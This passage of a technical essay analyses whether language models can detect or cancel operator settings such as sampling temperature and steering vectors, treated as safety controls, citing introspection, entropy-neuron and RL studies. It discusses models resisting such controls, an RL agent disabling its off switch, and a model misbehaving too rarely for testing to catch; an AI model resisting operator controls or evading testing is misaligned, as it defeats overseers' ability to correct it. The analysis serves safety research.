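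Means and range come under the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. In plain words, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, expresses it as

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the logarithms of the numbers of possible outcomes, disturbances and responses. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, so it represents insensitivity, while V(R) represents active compensation. Suppose the window can cost any whole number of degrees from 0 to 5 and the heater can add any whole number from 0 to 3. Six disturbances and four responses leave at least two possible outcomes, since 6/4 is more than 1. A heater that always aims for 20 degrees leaves three: 20, 19 and 18.

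The internal model principle in control theory states that, under suitable technical conditions, a system must contain a part that can itself generate every disturbance the system cancels completely (Sontag, *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*). For constant disturbances, that part is typically an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors.

Two more powerful heaters show why. The first supplies 4 degrees of heat for each degree by which the room is too cold. With the window open, the room settles at 19 degrees, with the heater supplying 4 degrees against a loss of 5. The room can never reach 20, because the heater would supply no heat at that temperature. The second heater has an integrator, so it keeps increasing its output while the room is below 20 degrees and stops at 20, by which time it is supplying 5. The stored 5 is its internal model of the window. Sontag finds the same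 arrangement in a mathematical model of how *E. coli* bacteria adapt to a steady concentration of a chemical. The principle doesn't apply to a system whose output is zero whatever happens, since it has nothing to cancel.

The word "model" suggests more than the mathematics proves. Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the spring in a bicycle's suspension meets the formal criteria for an internal model of the ground. Conant and Ashby made the related claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but according to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), their proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Neither the internal model principle nor Conant and Ashby's theorem implies that a language model would have to represent a setting, let alone be aware of it, to cancel its effect.

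### Within one run and across training

A model's weights don't change during use, so any adjustment within one run has to come from its activations or from the text it has written. If the operator varies the setting unpredictably, the model needs information about the current value to adjust to it.

Training can produce a model that compensates for a setting without detecting it. If developers train a model with the setting already in place, they keep the changes to the weights that give good results under that setting. The resulting model may offset the setting all the time, like a heater left at full power all winter to make up for an open window. When someone shuts the window, the room overheats. Similarly, a model whose behaviour swings past normal when the operator removes a setting had probably been compensating for it, so researchers could use removal as a test.

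But training under a setting doesn't always produce compensation. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied reinforcement-learning agents whose chosen actions were sometimes replaced with others. In one small grid world, an agent could drink whisky for an immediate reward, but a high share of its later actions would then be random. In another, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch.

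| Training method | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will then take the best available next action, so the estimate leaves out any later interference. Evolution strategies favour whatever raises the total reward, which includes the effects of interference. Ignoring interference was safe with the off switch but harmful with the whisky.

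Langlois and Everitt show that training produces a response to a modification only if two conditions hold in the problem the algorithm is solving. The modification must affect the reward directly, and the policy must be able to adapt to the modification in a way that affects the same reward. A developer who wants a model to keep responding to a setting therefore has to consider what the training algorithm optimises, as well as whether the setting was on during training.

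### The argument that global settings are harder to resist

A reconstruction of the inference from neuromodulation theory to safety controls has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A global setting carries no content for the model to recognise.
2. A model doesn't compensate for what it doesn't recognise.
3. A model can't locally repair the effects of a setting that acts everywhere.
4. Therefore, global settings are harder to resist than content interventions.

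A temperature of 1.3 has no topic, unlike a steering vector for "London", which brings the idea of London into the activations. This gives the first premise some appeal, but a change without content can still leave traces, as drug experiments on animals show. Researchers reward an animal for pressing one lever after it has received a drug and another lever after a dummy injection. According to the review *Next-Generation Psychedelic Drug Development*, trained animals can choose the correct lever at least 90 per cent of the time. Another review, *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder*, reports that rodents can also tell psychedelics from stimulants and opioids.

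In *The Use of Internal States to Guide Behavior*, rats learned to use a drug as a cue as well as they learned to use a light, whether the drug acted on the brain or on the rest of the body. One group's performance fell to chance when the researchers stopped giving it the drug cue. The rats needed training before they could use the cue, though, and the drug acted inside them, whereas temperature acts after a language model's forward pass. The analogy shows that a state with no content may still be detectable, but not that a language model can detect any particular setting.

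Models can also fail to recognise interventions that have content, such as injected concepts. Before their special training, none of the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested reported more than 8.1 per cent of the concepts injected.

The second premise is false as it stands. Thermostats, self-repairing networks and models trained under a setting can all compensate without recognising anything. A weaker version holds within a single run. If a setting varies unpredictably and no fixed response works, the model needs some information that depends on the setting's value to compensate, though that information can be as indirect as a thermostat's. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay, similarly explains that a controller has to distinguish two states of the world only if they call for different behaviour at some point.

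The third premise fits what happens when a model loses a few heads. The backups can take over because they are intact, and if an operator disturbed every head at once, there might be none left. But if the disturbance is the same everywhere, one correction can undo all of it. If an operator halves every signal at some point in a network, the disturbance is a single factor, and doubling every signal undoes it. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) supports this from control theory. Exact cancellation requires an exact internal model, which isn't a serious limitation when the disturbance is a constant or has only a few parameters.

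Most language models already cancel one global change, because they divide their activations by a number proportional to the activations' overall size before computing the logits. If an operator doubled every activation just before this division, the divisor would double too, and the logits would barely change. Doubling the activations in an earlier layer would have more effect, because later layers would still add their contributions at the original size. The division also contributes to self-repair. Deleting a head usually shrinks the activations, and the division then enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5 per cent of the effects they checked in their true-or-false task.

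Requisite variety explains why "global" is too broad a category here. Temperature and random activation noise are both global, but only temperature is easy to offset with a single adjustment, because it is one number, while noise added to 4,096 activations is 4,096 numbers that change with every draw. A steering vector also has 4,096 components, but if the operator always uses the same vector at the same strength, the model faces only two cases, on and off, and training could produce a model that subtracts the vector. How hard a setting is to resist depends on how many different values the operator can choose and how much the model can learn about the current value, and whether the setting has content doesn't determine either of these.

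Even if the argument succeeded, a setting that models cannot resist could still be useless as a safety control, because a control also has to move behaviour in a safe direction. Steering toward refusal is designed to do this, though researchers may have chosen the wrong vector. A global setting such as temperature only strengthens or weakens the preference already in the logits. Such a setting carries no content, which might keep a model from recognising it but also keeps it from favouring safe behaviour over unsafe behaviour.

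### Changes that destroy information

A model can't compensate for some changes, even with full information about them. Suppose two signals have values of 4 and 6. If a setting halves them to 2 and 3, a later step can restore them by doubling them, or an earlier step can cancel the effect by doubling them to 8 and 12. If the setting caps every signal at 3, both come out as 3. A later step can't recover 4 and 6 from two identical values, and no earlier step can make a signal come out above 3.

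Mathematicians call the first kind of change invertible. A change can be undone afterwards only if no two inputs give the same output, and it can be cancelled in advance only if some input produces the output the model needs. These conditions differ in general, but halving meets both and the cap meets neither. According to Touchette and Lloyd, a change preserves information only if it maps different states to different states.

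A model can counteract a setting that acts after the forward pass only by cancelling it in advance. Dividing the logits by a temperature above zero is invertible, so a model that could first multiply its logits by the same temperature would cancel it. At a temperature of exactly zero, the software picks the token with the highest logit, so the model cannot make it choose at random when one token is clearly ahead.

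Truncation also destroys information, but a model can still affect which tokens survive. With top-k sampling at k = 2, the network can't keep three tokens possible at the same step, but it can keep any particular token possible by raising its logit into the top two.

Adding noise is invertible only for a system that has access to the random numbers, which it could then subtract. Adding a known steering vector is also invertible, because subtracting the vector restores the activations. In terms of invertibility, temperature is more like steering than like truncation, even though temperature and truncation are both global and act at the same point in the loop.

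## Whether a model can tell its sampling temperature

A language model has no direct access to its sampling temperature, because the sampler acts after the forward pass. Its only evidence of the temperature is the tokens already sampled, so it has no evidence when it generates the first token of its first reply.

The sampler in vLLM, a program for serving models, applies temperature without dividing the logits by it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the sampler draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by T, adds it to that token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. With random numbers from the right distribution, this gives the same probabilities as softmax with temperature.

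An operator could write the temperature into the prompt, or a designer could let the network choose its own temperature, an idea that *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) explores. Otherwise, temperature does not directly change the forward pass, unlike a concept injected into the activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that models can detect an injected concept sooner than they can name it.

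### How much a token reveals

The earlier three-token distribution, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, can serve as an example. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between T = 1 and T = 2. Each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities at the two temperatures. The natural logarithm of that ratio, measured in nats, is easier to use because the evidence from successive tokens can then be added.

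| Token drawn | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Odds on T = 2 multiplied by | Evidence for T = 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.703 | 0.78 | −0.246 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.222 | 2.47 | +0.905 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.074 | 7.42 | +2.003 |

If the sampler is really running at T = 2, the average evidence per token is

$$D = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \approx 0.18 \text{ nats}$$

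where q is the distribution at T = 2 and p the distribution at T = 1. Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so they take about 26 tokens on average. At T = 1.1 the evidence falls to about 0.003 nats per token, and the same odds take about 1,550 tokens. For small changes, halving the change in temperature roughly quadruples the number of tokens needed.

This calculation assumes that the reader knows the model's true probabilities at every step, and it uses a model whose probabilities are fairly spread out across tokens. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a median entropy of only 0.02 nats per token when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was writing its own chat replies. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.003 has about that entropy. If every token were like that, telling T = 1.1 from T = 1 would take about 7,700 tokens. Real replies would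 probably require fewer, because a minority of less certain tokens can supply most of the evidence.

### Outside readers

Outsiders who have the model's probabilities can work out its temperature, using an amount of text in line with the illustration. Karvonen and colleagues wanted customers to be able to check that a supplier was running a model as advertised. With Llama 3.1 8B, their main test distinguished T = 1.1 from T = 1 within a few thousand tokens.

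That test also uses the random seed, which the model never receives. A simpler test uses only the average surprise of the drawn tokens, where a token's surprise is −ln p and p is its probability at the advertised settings. With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the simpler test still detected the temperature change from 1 to 1.1 when differences between the computers involved made the main test fail.

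Average surprise works as a thermometer because higher temperatures produce more unlikely tokens. In the three-token example, measured against the probabilities at T = 1, it is 0.13 nats at T = 0.5, 0.36 at T = 1 and 0.95 at T = 2. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, turns this into a general estimate. The most likely temperature is the value $\hat{T}$ at which the logits of the drawn tokens add up to what the model would predict:

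$$\sum_t z_t^{\text{drawn}} = \sum_t E[z_t \mid \hat{T}]$$

Mikhaylovskiy had small and medium-sized models write ten 200-token texts at each temperature in a range, then used the same models to estimate the temperature from the texts. For most models, the estimates were close to the true value in the middle of the range. They failed at low temperatures because different settings produce the same text there. They also drifted at high temperatures, for reasons Mikhaylovskiy couldn't explain.

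Estimates by a different model were much less reliable. Models from the same family could often estimate each other's temperatures well, but Gemma 3 1B's estimates for text by Qwen3 14B had little or no relation to the true temperature. The estimates also vary with the kind of text. Mikhaylovskiy applied the method to human writing, which has no sampling temperature, and got averages of 0.92 for Python code and 1.10 for jokes.

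An outsider also has the advantage of being able to send the same prompt repeatedly. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) recovered the sampling method and its settings for versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo. The cost ranged from $0.80 to $40 for four versions of GPT-3. The attack needs the model's original probabilities for the top two tokens. If the first token is ten times as likely as the second before sampling but appears only about 3.2 times as often, T must be about 2, because 3.2 is about the square root of 10. A model in the middle of a reply sees each context only once, so it can't count frequencies this way.

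According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), vLLM and OpenAI's API typically report probabilities computed from the raw logits, whatever temperature the sampler used. The temperature can be estimated from these probabilities and the sampled tokens together, but not from the probabilities alone. Operators can make this estimate less accurate. Naseh and colleagues tested a defence that caused an average error of about 0.1 in the inferred temperature.

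A reader can find traces of the temperature in a long text without seeing any probabilities. Dubois and colleagues measured how many words a text runs on average before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, and found 70 at T = 0.9, 121 at T = 1 and 685 at T = 1.1. But top-p sampling at 0.95 with T = 1 gave 84, so a reader relying on this measure could confuse it with a slightly lower temperature.

### The model as a reader of its own text

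A model would seem well placed to infer its sampling temperature, since it computed the token probabilities. Later forward passes can use activations from earlier positions, which carry much of the information in those probabilities.

G. and Lindsey found that models track surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was. In Llama-3.1-70B, the activations at layer 21 varied with surprise in an orderly way. Steering these activations toward high surprise made the next-token distribution more spread out, and steering them toward low surprise made it narrower. The same happened without steering when the base model (the version before chat training) continued passages of web text. Its entropy stayed roughly level at T = 1, fell over time at low temperatures and rose at high ones.

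So temperature does affect the network's later computation. Whether this counts as detection is less clear, because other causes can have the same effect. G. and Lindsey had five chat models read one another's answers, and every model's entropy was lowest on its own text. A surprising context may therefore result from a high temperature or from someone else having written the text.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when examining a model's outputs from outside. They compressed a model to 4-bit weights, which changes its outputs, then adjusted the temperature until the average surprise matched the original model's. Tests based on average surprise alone could then hardly tell the two apart. A model that tracked only its own average surprise could detect that something was unusual, but not that temperature was the cause.

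### Asking the model

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually replied that it didn't have one, and sometimes it confused the term with body temperature. Adding to the prompt that it was a language model with such a setting helped only occasionally.

They then asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants, consider from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low, and end with a one-word answer. At T = 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At T = 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

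Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal example of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Here the temperature shaped the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer. Gemini's account of how it had written a poem didn't meet this definition, since it included reading the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan used the temperature examples to clarify the concept and didn't measure how often the answers were right.

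Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash could tell their sampling temperature, which was varied from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Each model wrote three replies to each prompt at each temperature.

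All four models' answers followed the request: they nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after writing a factual one. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants. A reader who used the model's actual probabilities would have allowed for the request, because asking for a crazy sentence makes odd words likely at any temperature.

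In a second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at T = 0.5 or below and at T = 1.5 or above. They showed all four models each sentence with a description of the request. The models did no better than chance, whether they judged their own sentences or another model's. The models' original self-reports were no more accurate than other models' judgements. The abstract for the work's presentation at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, contains the same claims.

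One sentence is a short sample, but that may not fully explain the failure. In the three-token example, an ideal reader choosing between T = 0.5 and T = 1.5 would reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the right one after about 9 tokens drawn at the higher temperature, or 24 at the lower. Chat models are usually more certain of the next token than the model in the example, so a real sentence would provide less evidence. Still, the results suggest that the models judged temperature by how creative a sentence sounded and made little use of their own probabilities.

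Nobody had trained these models for the task, and training might make a large difference, as it did when Fonseca Rivera and Africa taught models to report steering vectors. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the network lacks the information. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. They could reverse the report by replacing the question's stored activations with those from a different question. When they limited the replacement to the directions that represent surprise and entropy, the report didn't change. The report evidently came from comparing the answer with the topic the model had planned, while the surprise signal affected the output by another route. A test that only asks a model for its temperature could miss effects like those of the surprise signal.

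### Whether privileged access matters

Song and colleagues object to calling the Gemini example introspection. They compare it to taking a sleeping person's temperature, then showing them the thermometer when they wake up and asking whether they have a fever. The right answer would show only that the person can read a thermometer. On their definition, introspection requires privileged access, which means the system must learn about its internal state by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

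*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version: an outsider who sees only the input and output must be unable to recover the quantity reliably, while the model can access it because its internal states encode it. The paper also overstates Song and colleagues' result by describing their experiment as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature. The experiment found no advantage for self-reports, but the outside models were at chance too.

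T never enters the forward pass, so any privileged access that helps a model infer it would most plausibly be to the model's own probabilities. Some evidence from other tasks suggests that models have such access. *Looking Inward* reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* reports a similar advantage for frontier models over their peers. A model with this kind of self-knowledge might be able to infer its temperature from less text than an outside observer would need.

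Privileged access matters most to people who want to learn about a model by asking it, because a self-report adds little when a reader could have worked out the same thing without it. It matters much less for whether a model can resist a safety control. A thermostat can control a heater using a reading that anyone with a thermometer could get. Similarly, a model that could infer its temperature from its own text would have the signal it needed to compensate, even though the operator already knows the temperature.

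### Long outputs and newer models

The reasoning models of 2026 can write thousands of tokens before they answer. In the three-token illustration, that would be enough to reveal even a change from T = 1 to T = 1.1. But nobody seems to have repeated the temperature test on these models, and outsiders can't run it on many closed ones. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had to flag every model that rejects or ignores a temperature setting. It kept them in the comparison because dropping OpenAI's reasoning models would have removed much of the frontier. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also couldn't apply its temperatures uniformly, especially to GPT-5 models. Open-weight reasoning models would be easier to test.

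The nearest evidence comes from *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) could tell when their written reasoning had been edited. The researchers altered half of the samples and warned the models of possible changes. Accuracy was mostly a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance. In a comparison on one set of questions, the models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own.

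Paraphrasing is perhaps the most similar of these edits to a change of temperature, because it alters the wording more than the content. When told that one step had been paraphrased, the models could identify which one only a few per cent of the time. Their success rates for identifying an inserted irrelevant step ranged from 42.5 to 89.5 per cent.

Some closed models do better. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2,772-item test in which some frontier models, when asked, could tell whether an assistant turn in a conversation was original or a replacement. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ever did.

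These experiments may underestimate how well a model could detect its temperature over a long output. A single edited step gives the model one chance to notice, but a changed temperature affects every token it samples, so the evidence accumulates as the model writes.

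## Whether a model can cancel a change of temperature

A model that knew its sampling temperature could cancel it by multiplying every logit by T before the sampler divides by T:

$$\frac{\exp(Tz_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(Tz_j/T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The left side is the distribution the sampler computes from the multiplied logits, and the right side is the model's ordinary distribution at T = 1. In the three-token example, the ordinary distribution is 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. To preserve it at another temperature, the network has to output logits that would give different probabilities at T = 1.

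| Sampler's temperature | Result if the network does nothing | What the network must produce to get 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990, 0.0099, 0.0001 | 0.703, 0.222, 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.703, 0.222, 0.074 | 0.990, 0.0099, 0.0001 |

At T = 2 the sampler takes the square root of each probability and rescales, so to cancel this the network has to square its probabilities beforehand. A rough correction also helps. If the network multiplies its logits by c, the effective temperature is T/c. With T = 2 and c = 1.6, the effective temperature is 1.25, and the third token has a probability of 0.023 instead of the 0.074 it would have with no correction. This removes about 80 per cent of the effect on that token. But if the network doubles its logits when the temperature is really 1, the effective temperature drops to 0.5. Current models judge their own temperature badly when asked, so a correction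 based on that judgement could easily make things worse.

### What rescaling can't restore

At T = 0 only the ranking of the logits matters. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so rescaling can't bring randomness back. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives the example of a model that simulates a coin and leans very slightly toward heads. Under greedy decoding it produces "Heads" every time. The network could rank a different token first for a different prompt, but it would still give the same answer each time a prompt was repeated.

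A network can in principle correct for a temperature just above zero, but its logits must be very precise. At T = 0.01, to keep one token ten times as likely as another, the network has to shrink the gap between their logits from 2.3 to 0.023. The sampler then multiplies any error in the logits by 100.

Truncation sets a different limit. Top-k sampling depends only on the ranking of the tokens, so with k = 2 the third token disappears at any scale. Top-p sampling does depend on the scale, but no scale recovers the original distribution. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, the third token survives only if the first two add up to less than 0.95, so its own probability has to exceed 0.05 and can't be the original 0.01. The network could halve its logits to get 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and all three tokens would survive, but the third would then come up seven times as often as it should.

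Truncation can also make a correct rescaling backfire. Suppose the network doubles its logits to cancel T = 2, and the software applies top-p at 0.95 before it applies temperature. The first token then has a probability of 0.990, so the software discards the other two and picks the first every time. If the software applies temperature first, the correction works, and top-p keeps two tokens, as it would at T = 1. To compensate properly, the model would need information about the order of the steps as well as the temperature.

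### Neurons that act like a temperature

Most networks can't rescale their logits by enlarging their final activations, because the normalisation step before the logits divides out any uniform enlargement. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a few neurons in the last layer rescale the logits anyway. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because changing their activity alters the entropy of the output more than changing other neurons does. They were puzzling because they had large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits.

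In GPT-2 Small, the final activations are a list of 768 numbers, which a matrix turns into logits. About a dozen directions in that 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on any logit, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Their output makes the activations larger overall, so the normalisation step divides everything by a bigger number and all the logits shrink together.

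Suppose the final activations are 3, 4 and 0, and the logits depend only on the first two. The size of the activations is the square root of 3² + 4² + 0², which is 5, so normalisation turns the first two into 0.6 and 0.8. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third activation, the size becomes 13 and the first two become 0.23 and 0.31. Every logit shrinks to 5/13 of its former value, which has the same effect as setting the sampler to T = 2.6. If this neuron were normally on, the network could cancel a sampler temperature of 2.6 by switching it off.

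To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They did this once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it. They found entropy neurons in five model families, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters.

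These neurons also respond to the text itself. When a model continues a passage that repeats earlier text, they lower its confidence, which limits the loss from confident but wrong predictions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, where removing the top three neurons changed the output's entropy much more than the prediction error.

Later work makes entropy neurons look less like a dedicated temperature control. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that removing them makes models more likely to copy an answer from the prompt instead of using what they learned in training, so the neurons can also affect which answer a model gives. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The two differ in confidence, but their entropy neurons were largely the same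 and had nearly the same properties, so these neurons can't explain the difference. If training does teach a model to offset a change of temperature, it may well do so through another mechanism.

Entropy neurons give networks a way to rescale their logits, but they don't show whether any network does so in response to its sampler. The most relevant evidence on that comes from training.

### Training at a fixed temperature

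In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers at a chosen sampling temperature, and the training algorithm makes the answers with high rewards more likely. If the temperature is so high that unlikely tokens ruin otherwise good answers, training should widen the gaps between the model's logits. The model would then offset the temperature without detecting it.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at three temperatures. They tracked the entropy of the model's output distribution after temperature was applied. Since the temperature stayed fixed during each run, any change in this entropy must have come from the network. They also tested each trained model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which the model had scored 62.0 before this training.

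| Training temperature | Entropy at the start | Entropy later | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.15 | below 0.2 throughout | 64.6 |
| 0.85 | about 0.26 | about 0.38 | 67.6 |
| 1.0 | about 0.4 | about 0.22 | 65.3 |

Only the run at T = 1.0 looks like compensation, because the network sharpened its logits and brought the entropy down. If the network had been keeping its entropy near a particular level, the three runs should have converged. Instead, the two hotter runs crossed, and the one that started with higher entropy finished below the other. At T = 0.6, compensation would have flattened the logits and raised the entropy, but the entropy stayed low.

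Liu and colleagues conjecture that rewards explain the pattern. Early in training, average rewards at T = 1.0 were roughly 3 to 4 per cent worse than at T = 0.85, and they think this pushed the model toward answers it was already confident in, while the better rewards at T = 0.85 encouraged it to keep exploring. Some compensation at T = 1.0 is therefore possible, because the randomness may have lowered the rewards and the lower rewards may have sharpened the logits. But the model evidently wasn't following a general rule of offsetting any temperature. The researchers control the entropy themselves, and recommend choosing a training temperature that keeps it near 0.3.

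Entropy also tends to fall during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to temperature. In *Scaling Up RL*, a different NVIDIA team (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and found that a higher temperature raised entropy at first but only delayed its decline. They did more to prevent the decline by letting each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further, and by penalising the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. A drop in entropy at high temperature is weak evidence that the model is compensating, because much of the drop might have happened anyway.

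*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) contains evidence against compensation. Its developers trained a model on programming problems at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Lower temperatures kept entropy steadier, while higher ones gave better results but could lead to an "entropy explosion". An earlier stage of training had also lowered the model's entropy, and further training at high temperature brought it back to a normal level. A model compensating for the high temperature should have sharpened its logits instead.

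A cleaner experiment would be to train copies of one model at different temperatures and then compare their logits at the same temperature. If training makes models compensate for temperature, the copies trained at higher temperatures should have sharper logits.

### Letting the model set the temperature

In two projects from 2026, the temperature was learned during training. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, kept the choice of temperature outside the network. They prove that the model's likelihood of writing any given text has a single peak as temperature varies. Their method favours temperatures at which well-rewarded texts are most likely, disfavours those at which badly rewarded texts are most likely, and draws the temperature for the next round of training accordingly.

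*Look Inward to Explore Outward* puts the choice inside the model. Before each token, a small added component reads the activations of the last layer and decides whether to keep the current temperature or draw a new one. The new value is

$$T = T_{\min} + u\,(T_{\max} - T_{\min})$$

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 whose distribution depends on the activations. Training rewards both the component and the rest of the network for correct answers. The component learned to use higher temperatures at uncertain steps of reasoning and lower ones for arithmetic and final answers.

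The learned temperature gave a modest gain across six mathematics benchmarks, where Qwen3-4B averaged 40.9 per cent with it and 39.6 per cent with a fixed temperature of 1.2, the best fixed setting. The method of Dang and colleagues averaged 38.8 per cent in the same comparison, below the best fixed setting, although it beat fixed temperatures in their own tests.

A model built this way already controls its own temperature, so it does not need to cancel a change. The operator can still choose the range, from T_min to T_max, but the model sets the temperature within that range. A developer who adopted this design to improve reasoning would give up most of temperature's value as an outside control, perhaps without thinking of the choice as a safety decision.

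### Within a single run

Ordinary models have no such component, and the available evidence suggests that base models reinforce a change of temperature instead of compensating for it. G. and Lindsey observed that entropy drifted upward at high temperatures and downward at low ones.

Base models have trouble keeping their entropy steady even at T = 1. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Human text stays about equally predictable, on average, from beginning to end, but the models' text became less and less predictable. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accumulated error, in which an odd token makes the next step more uncertain, which makes another odd token more likely.

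Larger models did better on programs but hardly any better on prose. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues consider typical for text, cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much training data. They didn't test whether models respond to an unexpected temperature. But a network that could regulate its own entropy should have been able to prevent this drift at T = 1. Since the models didn't prevent it, they seem unlikely to compensate at T = 1.3.

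Instruction-tuned models don't drift in the same way. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, much as a lower temperature does, and that the largest models end up with too little entropy. Such a model can tolerate a moderately higher temperature because its logits are already sharp. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Liu and colleagues used scored 62.0 on AIME 2024 at T = 0.6 and 61.2 at T = 1.0. On AIME 2025, it scored 48.4 and 45.4. The similar scores mostly reflect insensitivity to temperature, since a model can perform almost equally well at both temperatures without adjusting anything.

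### Producing a probability on request

To cancel a temperature change deliberately, a model would have to control its own output probabilities. Researchers have tested a simpler version of that skill by asking models for random choices, and many models do badly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers made each request 200 times.

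| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

Forbidding 42 didn't help much, because the model then chose 37 in 52 per cent of its answers. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can state the correct probabilities for a coin or a die but give heavily biased results when asked to simulate one.

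The failure isn't universal. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models' simulated coin flips were nearly even in one language but almost always landed on the same side in another. Most models came close to a uniform spread when asked for random four-digit PINs. Good results on one task evidently don't mean a model has general control over its probabilities.

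These tests are also harder in one respect than cancelling a temperature. A model has to override its bias towards "heads" to flip a fair coin, but it only has to strengthen or weaken its existing biases to cancel a temperature, so it might manage that even if it couldn't flip a fair coin. The operator can partly correct a biased coin by raising the temperature, since a model that picks heads 85 per cent of the time at T = 1 would pick it 70 per cent of the time at T = 2. In principle, a model that could set its own probabilities precisely could misbehave so rarely that ordinary testing would miss it.

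### Refusals and harmful answers

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides the most detailed recent measurements of how temperature affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. At each temperature, every model answered each request five times with different random seeds, the starting values for the sampler's random numbers. Another model labelled all 70,080 answers as refusing, partly complying or complying.

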